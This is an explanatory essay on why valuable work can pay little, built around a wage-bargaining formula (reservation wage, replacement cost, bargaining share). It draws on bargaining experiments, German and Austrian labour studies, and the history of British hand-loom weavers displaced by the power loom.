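# Why valuable work can pay little: outside options, correlated risk and replaceability

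## How pay is set between a floor and a ceiling

The paradox of value, or diamond–water paradox, is the observation that water is far more useful than diamonds and yet sells for far less. Adam Smith (1776) described it in *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, by distinguishing two meanings of "value". Value in use is how useful a thing is, and value in exchange is what other goods it will buy. Water has enormous value in use but hardly any value in exchange, and the reverse is true of diamonds. Work can show the same pattern. A technician who keeps a city's water clean does work the city could not live without, but may still earn an ordinary wage.

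In the 1870s the economists Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras explained why diamonds sell for more than water. They argued that the price of a good follows the value of its last unit and has little to do with the value of the whole supply. A household with plenty of water drinks some, washes with some and pours the rest on the garden. If it loses one bucket, the garden gets a bit less, so a bucket is worth only what the garden gains from it. Diamonds are so scarce that losing one means giving up a use that somebody cares about a good deal.

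The total value of a service is different from what the buyer would lose if one particular provider left. A city values clean water at almost everything it has, but if one water technician quits on Friday and an equally good one starts on Monday, the city loses only a weekend of work and the cost of hiring. That smaller loss limits what the city will pay to keep her, while the least she will accept depends on what she could earn elsewhere.

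### The formula

A worker's outside option is the best she can get if she makes no deal with this buyer, usually another job but sometimes self-employment or unemployment benefit. It determines her reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept, which is the floor in the bargain. This floor can be far from the legal minimum wage, which a government imposes.

A sensible buyer pays no more than the service is worth and no more than its replacement cost, which is what the buyer would pay to get the same service from another person or a machine. The lower of these two amounts is the wage ceiling. A worker's replaceability is how cheaply, quickly and fully the buyer can substitute someone or something else for her. If replaceability is high, the ceiling is low, however valuable the work.

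The gap between ceiling and floor is the surplus, which the two sides bargain over, and the fraction of it that goes to the worker is her bargaining share. Put together:

w = r + β(min(v, c) − r)

Here w is pay, r the reservation wage, β the bargaining share, v the value of the service to the buyer, c the replacement cost, and min(v, c) the smaller of v and c. The formula holds only when the ceiling is at least as high as the floor. Otherwise, no wage would be acceptable to both sides.

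Most of this is the standard wage bargain in labour economics, named after the mathematician John Nash. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, write it as the outside option plus a share of the gap between that option and the worker's productivity in the job. The version here puts the smaller of v and c where they have productivity. That one substitution matters a lot, as a single worker's pay per hour shows (β is 0.5 throughout):

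| Situation | v | c | r | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-in is available | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| The service becomes ten times as valuable | 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| No stand-in exists | 1,000 | none | 20 | 510 |
| No stand-in, and the higher value | 10,000 | none | 20 | 5,010 |
| A machine does the work for 18 | 1,000 | 18 | 20 | no deal |
| The machine remains and the worker's other job gets worse | 1,000 | 18 | 10 | 14 |

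The buyer gains 1,000 an hour from the work but could hire a stand-in for 30, so the buyer won't pay the worker more than 30. She could earn 20 in another job. They split the difference and settle on 25. When the service becomes ten times as valuable, her pay stays at 25, because the buyer could also get the extra 9,000 by hiring the stand-in.

If there is no stand-in, a buyer who loses this worker loses the whole 1,000. The gap between her floor of 20 and that ceiling is 980, and adding half of it, 490, to the floor raises her pay to 510. Her pay now depends on the value of the work, which it didn't when the buyer had a stand-in.

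Then suppose a machine can do the job for 18 an hour. The ceiling falls to 18, below her floor of 20, which is what another job pays. She takes that job and earns 5 an hour less than when she was paid 25. She loses more if the other job's pay then falls to 10, because she now accepts 14 for work that still brings the buyer 1,000 an hour.

### How well the numbers fit real workplaces

A half share is generous. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues averaged studies that follow individual workers to see how their pay changes with their firm's productivity or profits, and found that about 10 cents of each extra dollar reached the worker. With β at 0.1, the worker with a stand-in earns 21 an hour rather than 25, and the irreplaceable worker earns 118 rather than 510, which is still nearly six times her outside option.

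The figure of 0.1 may understate workers' share of the surplus, though, because it measures how much pay changes when the firm does better. In the formula above, pay doesn't change at all for a worker whose ceiling is her replacement cost. A sample of mostly replaceable workers and a few irreplaceable ones could therefore produce a small average even if every worker took half of the surplus.

The share depends partly on which side can wait longer. In *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith observed that a landlord or manufacturer could live for a year or two on what he already had, while many workmen could not last a week without employment. He allowed that each side might need the other equally in the long run, but for the master "the necessity is not so immediate". English law at the time also forbade workmen, but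 not their masters, to combine.

Some employers post a wage and don't negotiate. The floor and the ceiling still apply, and the employer picks the point between them. But individual bargaining is also common. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and found that most were willing to bargain. Labour market conditions predicted a firm's approach better than the firm's own characteristics did.

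The floor is harder to determine than the formula suggests. According to the formula, raising the reservation wage by a dollar should raise pay by 1 − β dollars, which is 50 cents if the worker's share is a half and 90 cents if it is a tenth. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues looked for this effect in Austria, which raised unemployment benefits for some workers and not for others in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Benefits are only part of the outside option, since most people who lose a job find another, so the researchers gave time without work a weight of about a tenth in that option. But a worker with better benefits would also bargain for more in her next job, which raises the expected effect to 48 cents per dollar of benefit. Allowing for people who don't claim benefits, and for benefits that run out, lowers it to 24 cents.

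They found less than one cent, and could rule out anything above three. The result held even for people who were likely to spend a long time unemployed. So whatever holds up pay in Austria, it is mostly not the level of unemployment benefit. Offers from other employers are a likelier candidate, which is why the outside option in the example is a job. (There is also a rival theory, in which an alternative affects pay only if it beats what the worker would have got from the bargain anyway.)

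On the buyer's side, the evidence suggests that replacing a worker costs well more than the stand-in's wage. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms where a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody did. The dead worker's colleagues earned about 0.6% more in the following year, whereas their pay would not have changed if firms could hire perfect substitutes at no cost. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the dead worker, and they were larger where few such workers were available locally. From these changes, the researchers estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. The range is wide because the estimate depends on modelling choices, such as whether to allow for colleagues working longer hours after the death, as the 65% figure does. Surveys of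 employers had typically put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay.

Costs of that size raise pay in the worked example. Suppose the stand-in charges 30 an hour and stays for five years, and that finding and training the stand-in costs 65% of one year's pay. Spread over five years, that cost adds 3.90 an hour, which raises the ceiling to 33.90 and the present worker's pay from 25 to 26.95. If the cost is 278% of a year's pay, the ceiling is 46.68 and the present worker's pay is 33.34. Friction in hiring therefore raises the pay of someone who already has the job, but it also makes it harder for her to find another if she loses this one.

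### From one worker to many

Suppose a waterworks employs four equally skilled technicians, each doing a different task. The most urgent task is worth 1,000 an hour, the next 300, the next 80 and the last 25. If any one of them quits, the other three cover the more urgent tasks, and only the task worth 25 goes undone. So the waterworks will pay at most 25 an hour to keep any one of them, even though the four together are worth 1,405. That 25 is the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of labour.

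Whether the technicians get 25 depends on who is competing with whom. If several employers could each put one more technician to work on a task worth 25, an employer who pays 22 will lose staff to one who offers 23, and pay will rise until employers gain nothing by poaching. Each technician's outside option is then about 25, so the floor has reached the ceiling. With no surplus to divide, the bargaining share no longer affects pay. This is the textbook result that pay equals marginal product, which the formula contains as a special case.

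Now turn the competition around. Let there be a crowd of other technicians, all just as good, none with anything better than 20 an hour elsewhere. Each is a stand-in for every other. Someone who asks for 25 will find a rival willing to work for 24, who will find a rival at 23, and the bidding stops only at 20, where the next person in line would rather take the other job. In the formula's terms, c has fallen to r. The surplus is zero, so pay is 20 whatever the bargaining share and however valuable the water. (Pay still equals marginal product if the waterworks can hire by the hour. It keeps adding hours until the last one is worth only 20.)

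Smith gave examples of employers competing for workers and of workers competing for jobs. A common labourer in New York earned the equivalent of two shillings sterling a day, more than in London, and food was cheaper there, although England was a much richer country. Smith attributed the higher pay to a scarcity of labourers. The colonies' population doubled every twenty or twenty-five years, but demand for labourers grew even faster, so employers had to bid against one another. Smith argued that in a rich country that had stopped growing, labourers would compete for work until pay fell to the lowest wage on which they could raise a family. His example was China, which he knew only from travellers' accounts, so it deserves less weight than New York. His general point, that growing demand raises pay when the number of available workers can't keep up, fits the formula well.

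The supply of workers can also catch up with demand because the job gets easier. The economists Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when technology takes over the tasks in an occupation that require the most expertise, more people qualify for the remaining work. Employment can then grow while pay falls, because the newly qualified people could replace existing workers.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a small model to illustrate how far scarcity can lift pay above the floor. Six coders each have an outside option worth 0.25, in units where one copy of an AI costs 1 to run. Firms compete for the coders and make no profit, so each coder earns what she contributes, 1.49, or about six times her outside option. Then six writers arrive who are weak at coding but strong where the coders are weak. Mixed teams produce far more, and everyone's pay rises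 to 4.13, even though the coders are no better at coding than before. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. The German study found a similar pattern in reverse, with pay falling for colleagues in other occupations when a manager or a highly skilled specialist died.

Imas and colleagues argue that the coders earn a premium because the supply of human skill is fixed. Firms can copy an AI's skill for the price of compute, the computing capacity that runs it. If one copy could do everything a coder does, the ceiling on a coder's pay would be 1.

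### The cost of living and the legal minimum wage

The reservation wage depends on a worker's alternatives, not on the price of food or housing. Suppose the worker in the last row of the table needs 16 an hour to live on. She still takes the job at 14, which leaves her 2 short, because the alternative at 10 would leave her 6 short. She makes up the difference from savings, relatives, a second job or public support, or she goes without.

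Smith thought wages could not stay that low for long. A man's "wages must at least be sufficient to maintain him", and usually a family as well, or the supply of workers would die out within a generation. This argument is about population over decades, so it doesn't limit what a worker might accept on a particular day. In the same chapter, Smith gave Bengal as a case where even the slower limit had failed. He wrote that the funds for employing people there were shrinking and that hunger was killing three or four hundred thousand people a year. He thought the misery in such a country would end only when the population had fallen to a number its remaining wealth could support.

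A legal minimum wage forbids deals that the two sides would otherwise strike. Suppose the worker is again paid 14 and the machine costs 18, and her fallback at 10 is self-employment, which the law does not cover. A minimum of 16 raises her pay to 16, and she keeps the job because she is still cheaper than the machine. Any minimum between 14 and 18 likewise moves part of the surplus from the buyer to her. A minimum above 18, such as 19, makes the buyer switch to the machine, which leaves her with 10 and no surplus to share.

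### When the same risk strikes everyone

So far we have treated each worker's alternative and each buyer's supply of replacements as separate. A correlated risk affects many people or systems at once, so they can't stand in for one another. It can weaken a worker's bargaining position by making all her alternatives worse together, or by leaving her with a loss that is hard to insure. It can also stop all of a buyer's usual providers at once, which strengthens the position of anyone who can still do the work.

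A worker loses more when her alternatives get worse at the same time as her job. If the machine in the table had affected only this job, she would have moved to the other at 20 and lost 5 an hour, but if it also cuts the other job's pay to 10, she loses 11. The ceiling may also fall, because other people who have lost their work start applying for hers. Smith described this happening in a declining country, where people from the better trades crowd into the lowest one, which already has too many workers of its own, and its wages sink to bare subsistence.

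Insurance would help, but an insurer covers some people's losses with everyone else's premiums, and when a whole trade or town has losses in the same year, too few others are left to cover them. A worker without insurance has to settle sooner for whatever job she can get. How much this lowers pay is uncertain. The Austrian reforms suggest that better benefits do little for the wages of people in work, but those reforms came while other jobs were available. In the model of Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, if a worker has no prospect of another job, her only outside option is unemployment benefit, and an extra dollar of it should add 90 cents to her pay. That estimate is not reliable, because the model was so far off in ordinary times.

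A buyer's position changes just as sharply when all the possible replacements become unavailable at once. If one technician leaves, the waterworks loses 25 an hour. If all four leave, it loses 1,405, or about 351 for each of them. A strike deliberately creates this situation. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that bargains with two groups of workers, who first choose whether to organise together or apart. The groups form one union if they can replace each other and two if they need each other. If the waterworks had only two technicians, the pair would be worth 1,300 an hour, but either one leaving alone would cost it just 300, so they would gain a great deal by stopping together. A pilot and an aircraft mechanic, by contrast, can each already stop a flight alone, because the plane can't take off without both of them.

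Machines can all stop at once without anyone planning it. Suppose every machine that does the work for 18 runs on the same software, and the software fails. During the outage, a person who can do the job by hand has no replacement, and her pay under the formula is 510 an hour. But she has to be available when the outage happens. If the machines fail one hour in a thousand, keeping her on call saves the buyer an average of 1 an hour when the service is worth 1,000, and 10 when it is worth 10,000. Neither covers a wage of 20, so she will probably have left for other work long before the outage. Keeping her would be worthwhile only if the service were worth more than 20,000 an hour or the machines failed more often.

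## Experiments on what an alternative or a rival is worth

The wage formula starts from a worker's outside option and splits what is left. Many wage models in economics do the same, but some game theorists think this gets the role of an alternative wrong, and experiments can test their objection.

### Two theories of the alternative

Suppose nobody can replace the water technician, whose work is worth 1,000 an hour, and another employer offers her 400. If she and her employer split the remaining 600 equally, she gets 400 plus 300, or 700 an hour.

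The outside option principle instead starts from what the two would agree on if neither could go anywhere else, which is 500 each if they are equally patient. An outside offer of 400 doesn't change that, because the buyer won't believe a threat to give up 500 for 400. If the offer is 600, she would leave, so the buyer has to pay 600 to keep her but has no reason to pay more.

The same reasoning applies to the buyer's alternatives. A buyer who can hire a stand-in for 30 would keep 970 of the 1,000 without her. An even split would leave the buyer only 500, so the threat to hire the stand-in is credible, and she can keep the job only by asking for no more than 30. Splitting the difference would give her 25. Both theories predict low pay for work worth 1,000 an hour, and their predictions differ by only 5.

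They disagree more about what makes pay move. In the table, v is the value of the work, c the replacement cost and r the worker's reservation wage, and both sides are equally patient:

| Situation | v | c | r | Pay if they split the difference | Pay under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-in is available | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| The worker's other job gets worse | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
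| The stand-in gets dearer | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| No stand-in, other job pays 20 | 1,000 | none | 20 | 510 | 500 |
| No stand-in, other job pays 400 | 1,000 | none | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| No stand-in, other job pays 600 | 1,000 | none | 600 | 800 | 600 |

When her other job gets worse, splitting the difference costs her 5 an hour. Under the outside option principle she loses nothing, because her pay didn't depend on that job. When the stand-in's price goes up by 10, she gets half of the increase by splitting the difference and all of it under the principle. So if the principle is right, a replaceable worker should worry much more about what her replacement costs than about her second-best job, as long as that job pays less than the replacement costs.

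The principle assumes that bargaining is a series of offers and counter-offers, and that both sides lose something by delay. Each compares today's offer with what it could get by holding out until tomorrow. An alternative that neither side would take doesn't affect that comparison unless talks might collapse by accident, because someone loses their temper or a deadline passes. In that case, a worker with only 20 to fall back on has more to fear than a worker with 400, and may settle for less. Strike pay or savings also let a worker hold out longer during a dispute without leaving, which was Smith's point about masters and workmen.

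### Two people and a sum of money

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the theories against each other with real money. Two players took turns proposing how to divide £7, and the sum shrank each time they failed to agree. One of them could also stop bargaining and take an outside option worth nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the game. Leaving aside the small advantage of making the first offer, splitting the difference predicts that the player with the outside option gets £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50 in the three games. The outside option principle predicts £3.50, £3.50 and £4.

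The outside option principle predicted the agreements better than splitting the difference did. Economists usually handled outside options by splitting the difference, an approach the researchers called naive.

When the option is worth £2, the principle predicts an even split, but people like even splits anyway. Players might have agreed on £3.50 because it seemed fair, without thinking about whether a threat was believable.

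Later experiments suggest that fairness does explain a good part of it. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) let people bargain much more freely. They recruited 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, and gave each pair five minutes to divide 150 hens between their virtual chicken farms. Participants sold the eggs to the experimenters for a euro cent or a yen each. A pair could chat, make offers, withdraw them or walk out. The game had twelve versions, which differed in how many eggs each farm got from a hen, how heavily the farm was taxed and how many hens each player would have without a deal.

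Pairs agreed on equal earnings more often than on anything else, sometimes even when one player would have earned more by refusing to deal. A fair number of pairs still chose an even split in games where it cost that player up to 44% of the outside option, but hardly any did where it cost 62% or more.

Averaged over all the agreements, though, the outside option principle came closest to what people did, since it predicts an even split when both sides can accept one and otherwise the closest split to even that both can accept. A rule that gives both players the same gain over their outside options came second. The Nash solution, the standard one in wage models, did poorly. (In the wage example, equal gains and the Nash solution with equal bargaining shares give the same result, because every dollar the buyer gives up goes to the worker. They differ when one farm gets more out of a hen than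 the other.) Participants seemed to care how much money each side ended up with, which the Nash solution does not take into account.

Outside options that nobody would take may still have some effect. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) randomly varied each player's outside option from round to round. If people split the difference, an extra dollar in a player's outside option should add 50 cents to what that player gets, but it added only about 25 cents. That is less than splitting the difference predicts, and more than the outside option principle predicts unless many of the options were large enough to be worth taking.

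*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. The data largely refuted game theory's predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, players with one seemed to expect this, and pairs often wasted money. The theory was still somewhat useful for comparing games, because behaviour tended to differ more between games where the predictions differed more.

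So the outside option principle is probably the better rough guide of the two, but it doesn't explain why two people dividing a sum of money so often split it evenly. These even splits are a problem for the whole account of low pay, because they make it less obvious why someone whose work is worth 1,000 an hour would ever settle for 25 or 30.

### What happens when rivals join in

The technician competes with others for the buyer, and that seems to explain most of the difference. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran a two-person bargaining game and a market game in each of the four cities. In the bargaining game, one person proposed how to divide a sum, about $10 in most sessions, and the other accepted or refused. If the other refused, both got nothing. In the market game, several bidders, usually nine,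 each named a price for a single item that was worth the same to all of them. One seller then accepted or refused the highest bid, and the losing bidders earned nothing.

If people care only about money, theory predicts that one side will get almost everything in both games. In one, the person who receives a proposal should accept any offer, however small, so the proposer should offer very little. In the other, bidders should outbid one another until the seller gets almost everything.

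The results of the bargaining game didn't match the theory in any of the four cities. By the last of ten rounds, the most common offer was half of the money in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, somewhat less in Tokyo, and 40% in Jerusalem. People also turned down a substantial number of offers, which cost them money. In the market game, the results matched the theory in all four cities. Within a few rounds the winning bid rose to almost the full value of the item, and the seller took nearly all of the gain.

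Bidders probably disliked a bad deal as much as players in the bargaining game did, but competition from other bidders meant they couldn't block it by refusing. In the bargaining game, someone who gets an insulting proposal can refuse it, and then the proposer loses too. That risk keeps proposals generous. A bidder who holds out for an even split loses the item to someone who bids 60%, who loses it to someone who bids 70%, and the lopsided deal goes ahead without either of them.

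The game can model competition on either side of the labour market. The employer gets nearly the whole surplus when nine technicians bid for one job by offering to work for less, and the technician gets it when nine employers bid for her. In theory, two bidders are enough to produce this result, provided each can supply exactly what the other does.

*Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) cites several other laboratory markets in which prices settled at the competitive level, usually within a few rounds, even when one side ended up with all of the income.

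Real jobs differ from these markets in ways that help workers. The seller in the market game could switch bidders at no cost and needed nothing from the winner after the round. A waterworks that pushes its technician's pay down to the lowest she will accept still has to rely on her for the next year, and she may not hurry when a pump fails on a Sunday. It would also have to find and train a rival before it could replace her. The experiments also involved small sums, and no bidder needed the money for rent, which might have made people either more stubborn or less.

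### Benefits and job offers

Austrian reforms that raised unemployment benefits for only some workers came fairly close to assigning outside options at random. Jäger and colleagues found that pay hardly moved, although splitting the difference predicted a clear rise. The outside option principle implies a response close to zero, because hardly anyone would leave a job to live on benefits and employers know this.

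Pay responded no more among people who had switched jobs, and so had recently agreed on new terms, which suggests that slow changes to pay in existing jobs don't explain the result. Pay also responded no more among low-paid workers, or among people who had recently been out of work, who presumably had a good idea of what the benefits were.

This supports the outside option principle, but other explanations fit too. An employer who sets one wage for everyone in a job, for instance, won't adjust it to each applicant's benefits either. The comparison would also miss any effect that reached both groups. If better benefits raised pay across a whole industry, workers whose own benefits hadn't changed would have got the rise too, and the difference between the groups would still have been about zero.

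A job offer gives a worker a more serious threat than unemployment does, because people do leave for other jobs. But nobody records the offers people could have had, so Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, used German employment data to infer workers' options from where similar workers had ended up. A technician has many options if people in her town with the same training work at waterworks, breweries and hospitals all over the region, and few if nearly all of them work at one plant. The researchers used this spread to build an index of each worker's options, which reflects commuting costs, preferences and skills, and then used a model to estimate how much the index affects the earnings of equally productive people.

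They found that differences in options explain 20% of the gap in earnings between men and women. If women earn 80 for every 100 that men earn, that would be 4 of the 20-point difference. Women had fewer options mostly because commuting was, in effect, a greater burden for them.

Where people work depends on both what they wanted and what they could get, and the data can't fully separate the two. A woman who works near home may have turned down jobs further away, or may never have heard of any. The 20% figure also depends on the model being roughly right about how outside options affect pay.

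A change in the law gives evidence that depends less on a model. *Outside options drive wage inequalities in continuing jobs*, a study of a German crafts reform, uses a large panel of employers and their staff to compare crafts that the reform deregulated with those it didn't. Five years later, pay in the deregulated crafts had risen by 5% less. The gap came mainly from employers whose typical wage had gone up a lot after the reform, which the researchers take as a sign that employees had asked for more, not that employers had pushed pay down. They attribute the gap to a change in outside options. But deregulation could also have brought in competitors who undercut the existing firms, which would have lowered the value of the work itself.

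Workers can use an alternative only if they know about it, and many seem not to. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* compares what German employees thought they could earn elsewhere with objective benchmarks. People whose pay would change by 10% if they moved to their outside option expected a change of only 1%. They judged what other employers paid by their own wage, so workers at low-paying firms underestimated what they could get. When the researchers told people what similar workers earned, those people corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for job search and pay negotiation. Some workers' reservation wages are therefore lower than their real alternatives would justify, and pay may not rise when those alternatives improve because workers haven't noticed the improvement.

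The Austrian and German results are compatible. Suppose a technician earns 30 an hour at a waterworks, could earn 28 at a brewery and would get 15 in unemployment benefit. Raising the benefit to 18 doesn't help her bargain, but if the brewery raises its offer to 33, the waterworks has to match it or lose her. To explain the Austrian result, we need the fact that workers can't credibly threaten to quit and live on benefits. The availability of other jobs isn't enough, because the predicted wage rise of at least 24 cents per dollar of extra benefit already allowed for them.

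The laboratory response of about 25 cents fits less well with the response of less than one cent in Austria. One possible reason is that the players in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment knew each other's outside options exactly. An employer rarely knows what benefits an applicant could claim, and the applicant has little reason to mention them.

### What an employer pays to keep the others

The German study of worker deaths concerns the employer's alternatives. When a worker dies unexpectedly, the firm loses someone who could cover for the others, and must pay to hire a replacement if it wants one. Both theories predict that the remaining workers will then earn more.

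To find unexpected deaths, Jäger and colleagues left out anyone with a hospital stay or a long sick leave in the previous five years. They paired each worker who died with a living worker of the same age, sex and level of education who had similar pay and worked at a firm of the same size. They matched the pairs as of four years before the death, when all the firms had between 3 and 30 full-time employees.

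In the first year after a death, full-time colleagues each earned about 0.6% more, or €187 on average. All the colleagues together earned €1,671 more in that year and €4,241 more over five years, and the five-year total was about 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. The firms made only 0.4 extra hires per death in the first year, so some must have been short-handed for a good while.

Pay might rise after a death for other reasons. Colleagues may have wanted more money to stay because the workplace had become sadder or seemed more dangerous. But then more of them should have left, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Some may also have moved up into the dead worker's position. Pay did rise more for people who ranked below the person who died, but it seems to have risen for those above as well, although that estimate is imprecise. Longer hours could explain part of the increase,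 and the records on hours are thin.

The evidence is weaker on whether pay rises more when replacements are scarce, which is the question that matters most for replaceability. Colleagues in the same occupation gained €187 where few local people did that kind of work and €122 where many did, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Gains were, if anything, larger where local unemployment was high, the opposite of what one would expect if unemployment made workers easier to replace and so gave firms less need to raise pay. The researchers suggest that a bigger and less selective pool of applicants may make it harder to find the right person. If so, high unemployment doesn't make existing workers quite as replaceable as the market game implies, at least in small firms that need particular skills.

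These results can't settle which theory of bargaining is right. The researchers estimated replacement costs with a model in which firms post wages and don't bargain, but a bargaining model gave similar predictions. They had no usable figures on revenue or productivity, so they couldn't measure the surplus or the colleagues' share of it. They excluded firms where several people died in the same year, to avoid picking up disasters. The €187 is therefore what a colleague gains when a firm loses one person and everybody else is still there to help. That situation is very different from losing all four technicians at once.

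## Jobs that grew while their pay fell: hand-loom weavers and inventory clerks

Growing demand for a kind of work raises its pay only while the people who can do it are scarce. British cotton weavers earned good money for about 25 years around 1800. Their pay then fell below where it had started, and for part of that decline their numbers were still growing. In the United States, the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled between 1980 and 2018, while their real hourly pay fell by 13%.

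### Cheap yarn and the weavers' good years

To make cotton cloth, workers spin raw cotton into yarn and then weave the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Machines cut that to 2,000 hours around 1780 and to 300 by about 1795, as Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Weaving had no such machine yet. Weavers worked at hand looms in their own cottages, and manufacturers supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece.

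Weavers gained a good deal when yarn got cheaper, because manufacturers suddenly had far more yarn than the existing weavers could use and had to compete for workers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates how much from the accounts of a standard printing cloth. Between 1800 and 1817, a 29-yard piece sold for about 300 pence and contained 189 pence of yarn. A good weaver working full time made just over two pieces a week, which left at most 234 pence, or 19½ shillings, for a week's weaving before the manufacturer covered his own costs.

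Around 1770 a weaver had earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. If that had still been true after 1800, Allen calculates, the same piece would have sold for 245 pence. The other 55 pence, or about 116 pence a week, was what weavers got for being scarce. Over the whole period from 1793 to 1817 this premium raised their earnings by 93%, which puts them about 35% above a building labourer. (Allen also writes that weavers earned double or triple a labourer's wage. That may be true of the best years, but it is far above his own average.)

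His figures for the industry show how fast the trade grew and when the power loom, a weaving machine driven by steam, took it over:

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power | Cotton yarn woven (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% | 6 |
| 1792 | 95,000 | very few | 0% | 29 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 55 |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 2,400 | 1% | 63 |
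| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 80 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 150 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 109,000 | 71% | 195 |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | 360 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 | 97% | 370 or more |

The last column is a rough measure of cloth output, based on Allen's assumption that a hand-loom weaver used 300 pounds of cotton yarn a year, or 150 in 1780, when the lengthwise threads were still linen.

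Between 1780 and 1806 the number of weavers grew fivefold and their pay rose, so demand for weaving must have grown even faster than the workforce. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little money to start and could be done at home. Acemoglu and Johnson describe men, women and children taking it up, including many former spinners who had lost their work to machines. By the early nineteenth century, according to Allen, one British man in ten was weaving cotton. In a trade that easy to enter, pay stays high only while demand grows faster than the workforce.

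### Too many weavers, then too many looms

The two accounts differ on when weavers' pay fell. Acemoglu and Johnson write that weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Allen writes that their earnings stayed high until about 1817 and collapsed in the 1820s. They agree that by the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand-loom weaver.

In 1820, power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. The amount of yarn woven each year rose by about 25 million pounds between 1806 and 1820, and power looms took about 8 million of that. Weaving those 8 million pounds by hand would have employed about 27,000 more people, in a trade that already had 240,000. Losing that much work seems unlikely to have halved all hand weavers' pay.

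Over the same years the trade gained 56,000 hand-loom weavers, even as their pay fell. This suggests that more people had become willing to weave at any given rate, since a drop in demand alone should have reduced both their numbers and their pay. The obvious reason is that the trade was easy to enter, and the end of the war with France in 1815 probably added people looking for work. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that weavers had few outside options. A weaver who refused a lower rate could expect the manufacturer to take the yarn to another cottage, much like the technician whose rivals have nothing better than 20 an hour elsewhere.

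The power loom could limit pay before it wove much cloth, though, because a manufacturer won't pay a weaver more than it would cost to weave the same piece by machine. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 trying and failing to make it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport had a better design by 1802, but its shuttle crossed the cloth only about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, compared with 65 for a good hand-loom weaver.

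Horrocks's loom could compete anyway, as much because of labour as engineering. A factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day. Women operated it for about 11 shillings a week in Allen's cost estimates, less than hand-loom weavers earned. From 1803 a separate machine prepared the thread before it went on the loom, so one weaver with an assistant could look after two looms.

From these costs, Allen calculates that with cloth at 300 pence a piece, a power loom needed 33 crossings a minute to compete with a hand-loom weaver, slightly fewer than Horrocks had achieved. The ceiling on weavers' pay was therefore already close to what they were earning in 1803, and further rises would have made the power loom clearly cheaper. To compete with weavers on their old pay of 70% of a labourer's wage, the loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute, a speed that power looms reached shortly before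 1822. So within twenty years the ceiling had fallen by roughly half. It kept falling because average speeds reached about 100 by 1836 and 130 a few years later.

That ceiling took effect only as fast as manufacturers could build mills. They had 14,150 power looms in 1820 and 100,000 in 1832. In those twelve years the amount of yarn woven nearly doubled, and power looms wove all of the extra yarn. But there were still 227,000 hand-loom weavers in 1832, only 13,000 fewer than in 1820. Many weavers stayed despite the bad pay, which is some evidence that they had few other options. Over the next thirteen years nearly three-quarters of the remaining jobs disappeared.

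New weavers entering the trade therefore probably caused most of the fall in pay before 1820, and the power loom caused most of it afterwards. If Allen is right that earnings held up until 1817, the power loom accounts for a larger share of the fall. When a trade has too many workers, some eventually leave and pay recovers for the rest. But once a machine can do the work more cheaply, thousands can leave without raising anyone's pay, because manufacturers replace them with power looms.

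### High pay made the machine worth building

High pay during the weavers' good years helped bring the power loom into use. Allen argues that inventors could sell a slow, primitive loom only because the labour it saved was so expensive. If weavers had stayed on 70% of a labourer's wage, a loom would have had to be twice as fast to be profitable. He doubts that anyone would have funded the extra years of development, and says the power loom might never have been invented.

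The case of Ulster's linen weavers gives the argument some support. In the 1840s, power looms had nearly replaced hand weaving of cotton in Britain and needed only minor changes to weave linen, but Irish linen weavers still worked by hand. Irish labour was so cheap, at about a shilling a day, that power looms would have saved little money. Then the Famine killed or drove out much of the population, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms. This is only one industry in one region, and wages may not explain all of the delay, because the looms also needed further technical work before they could weave every kind of linen.

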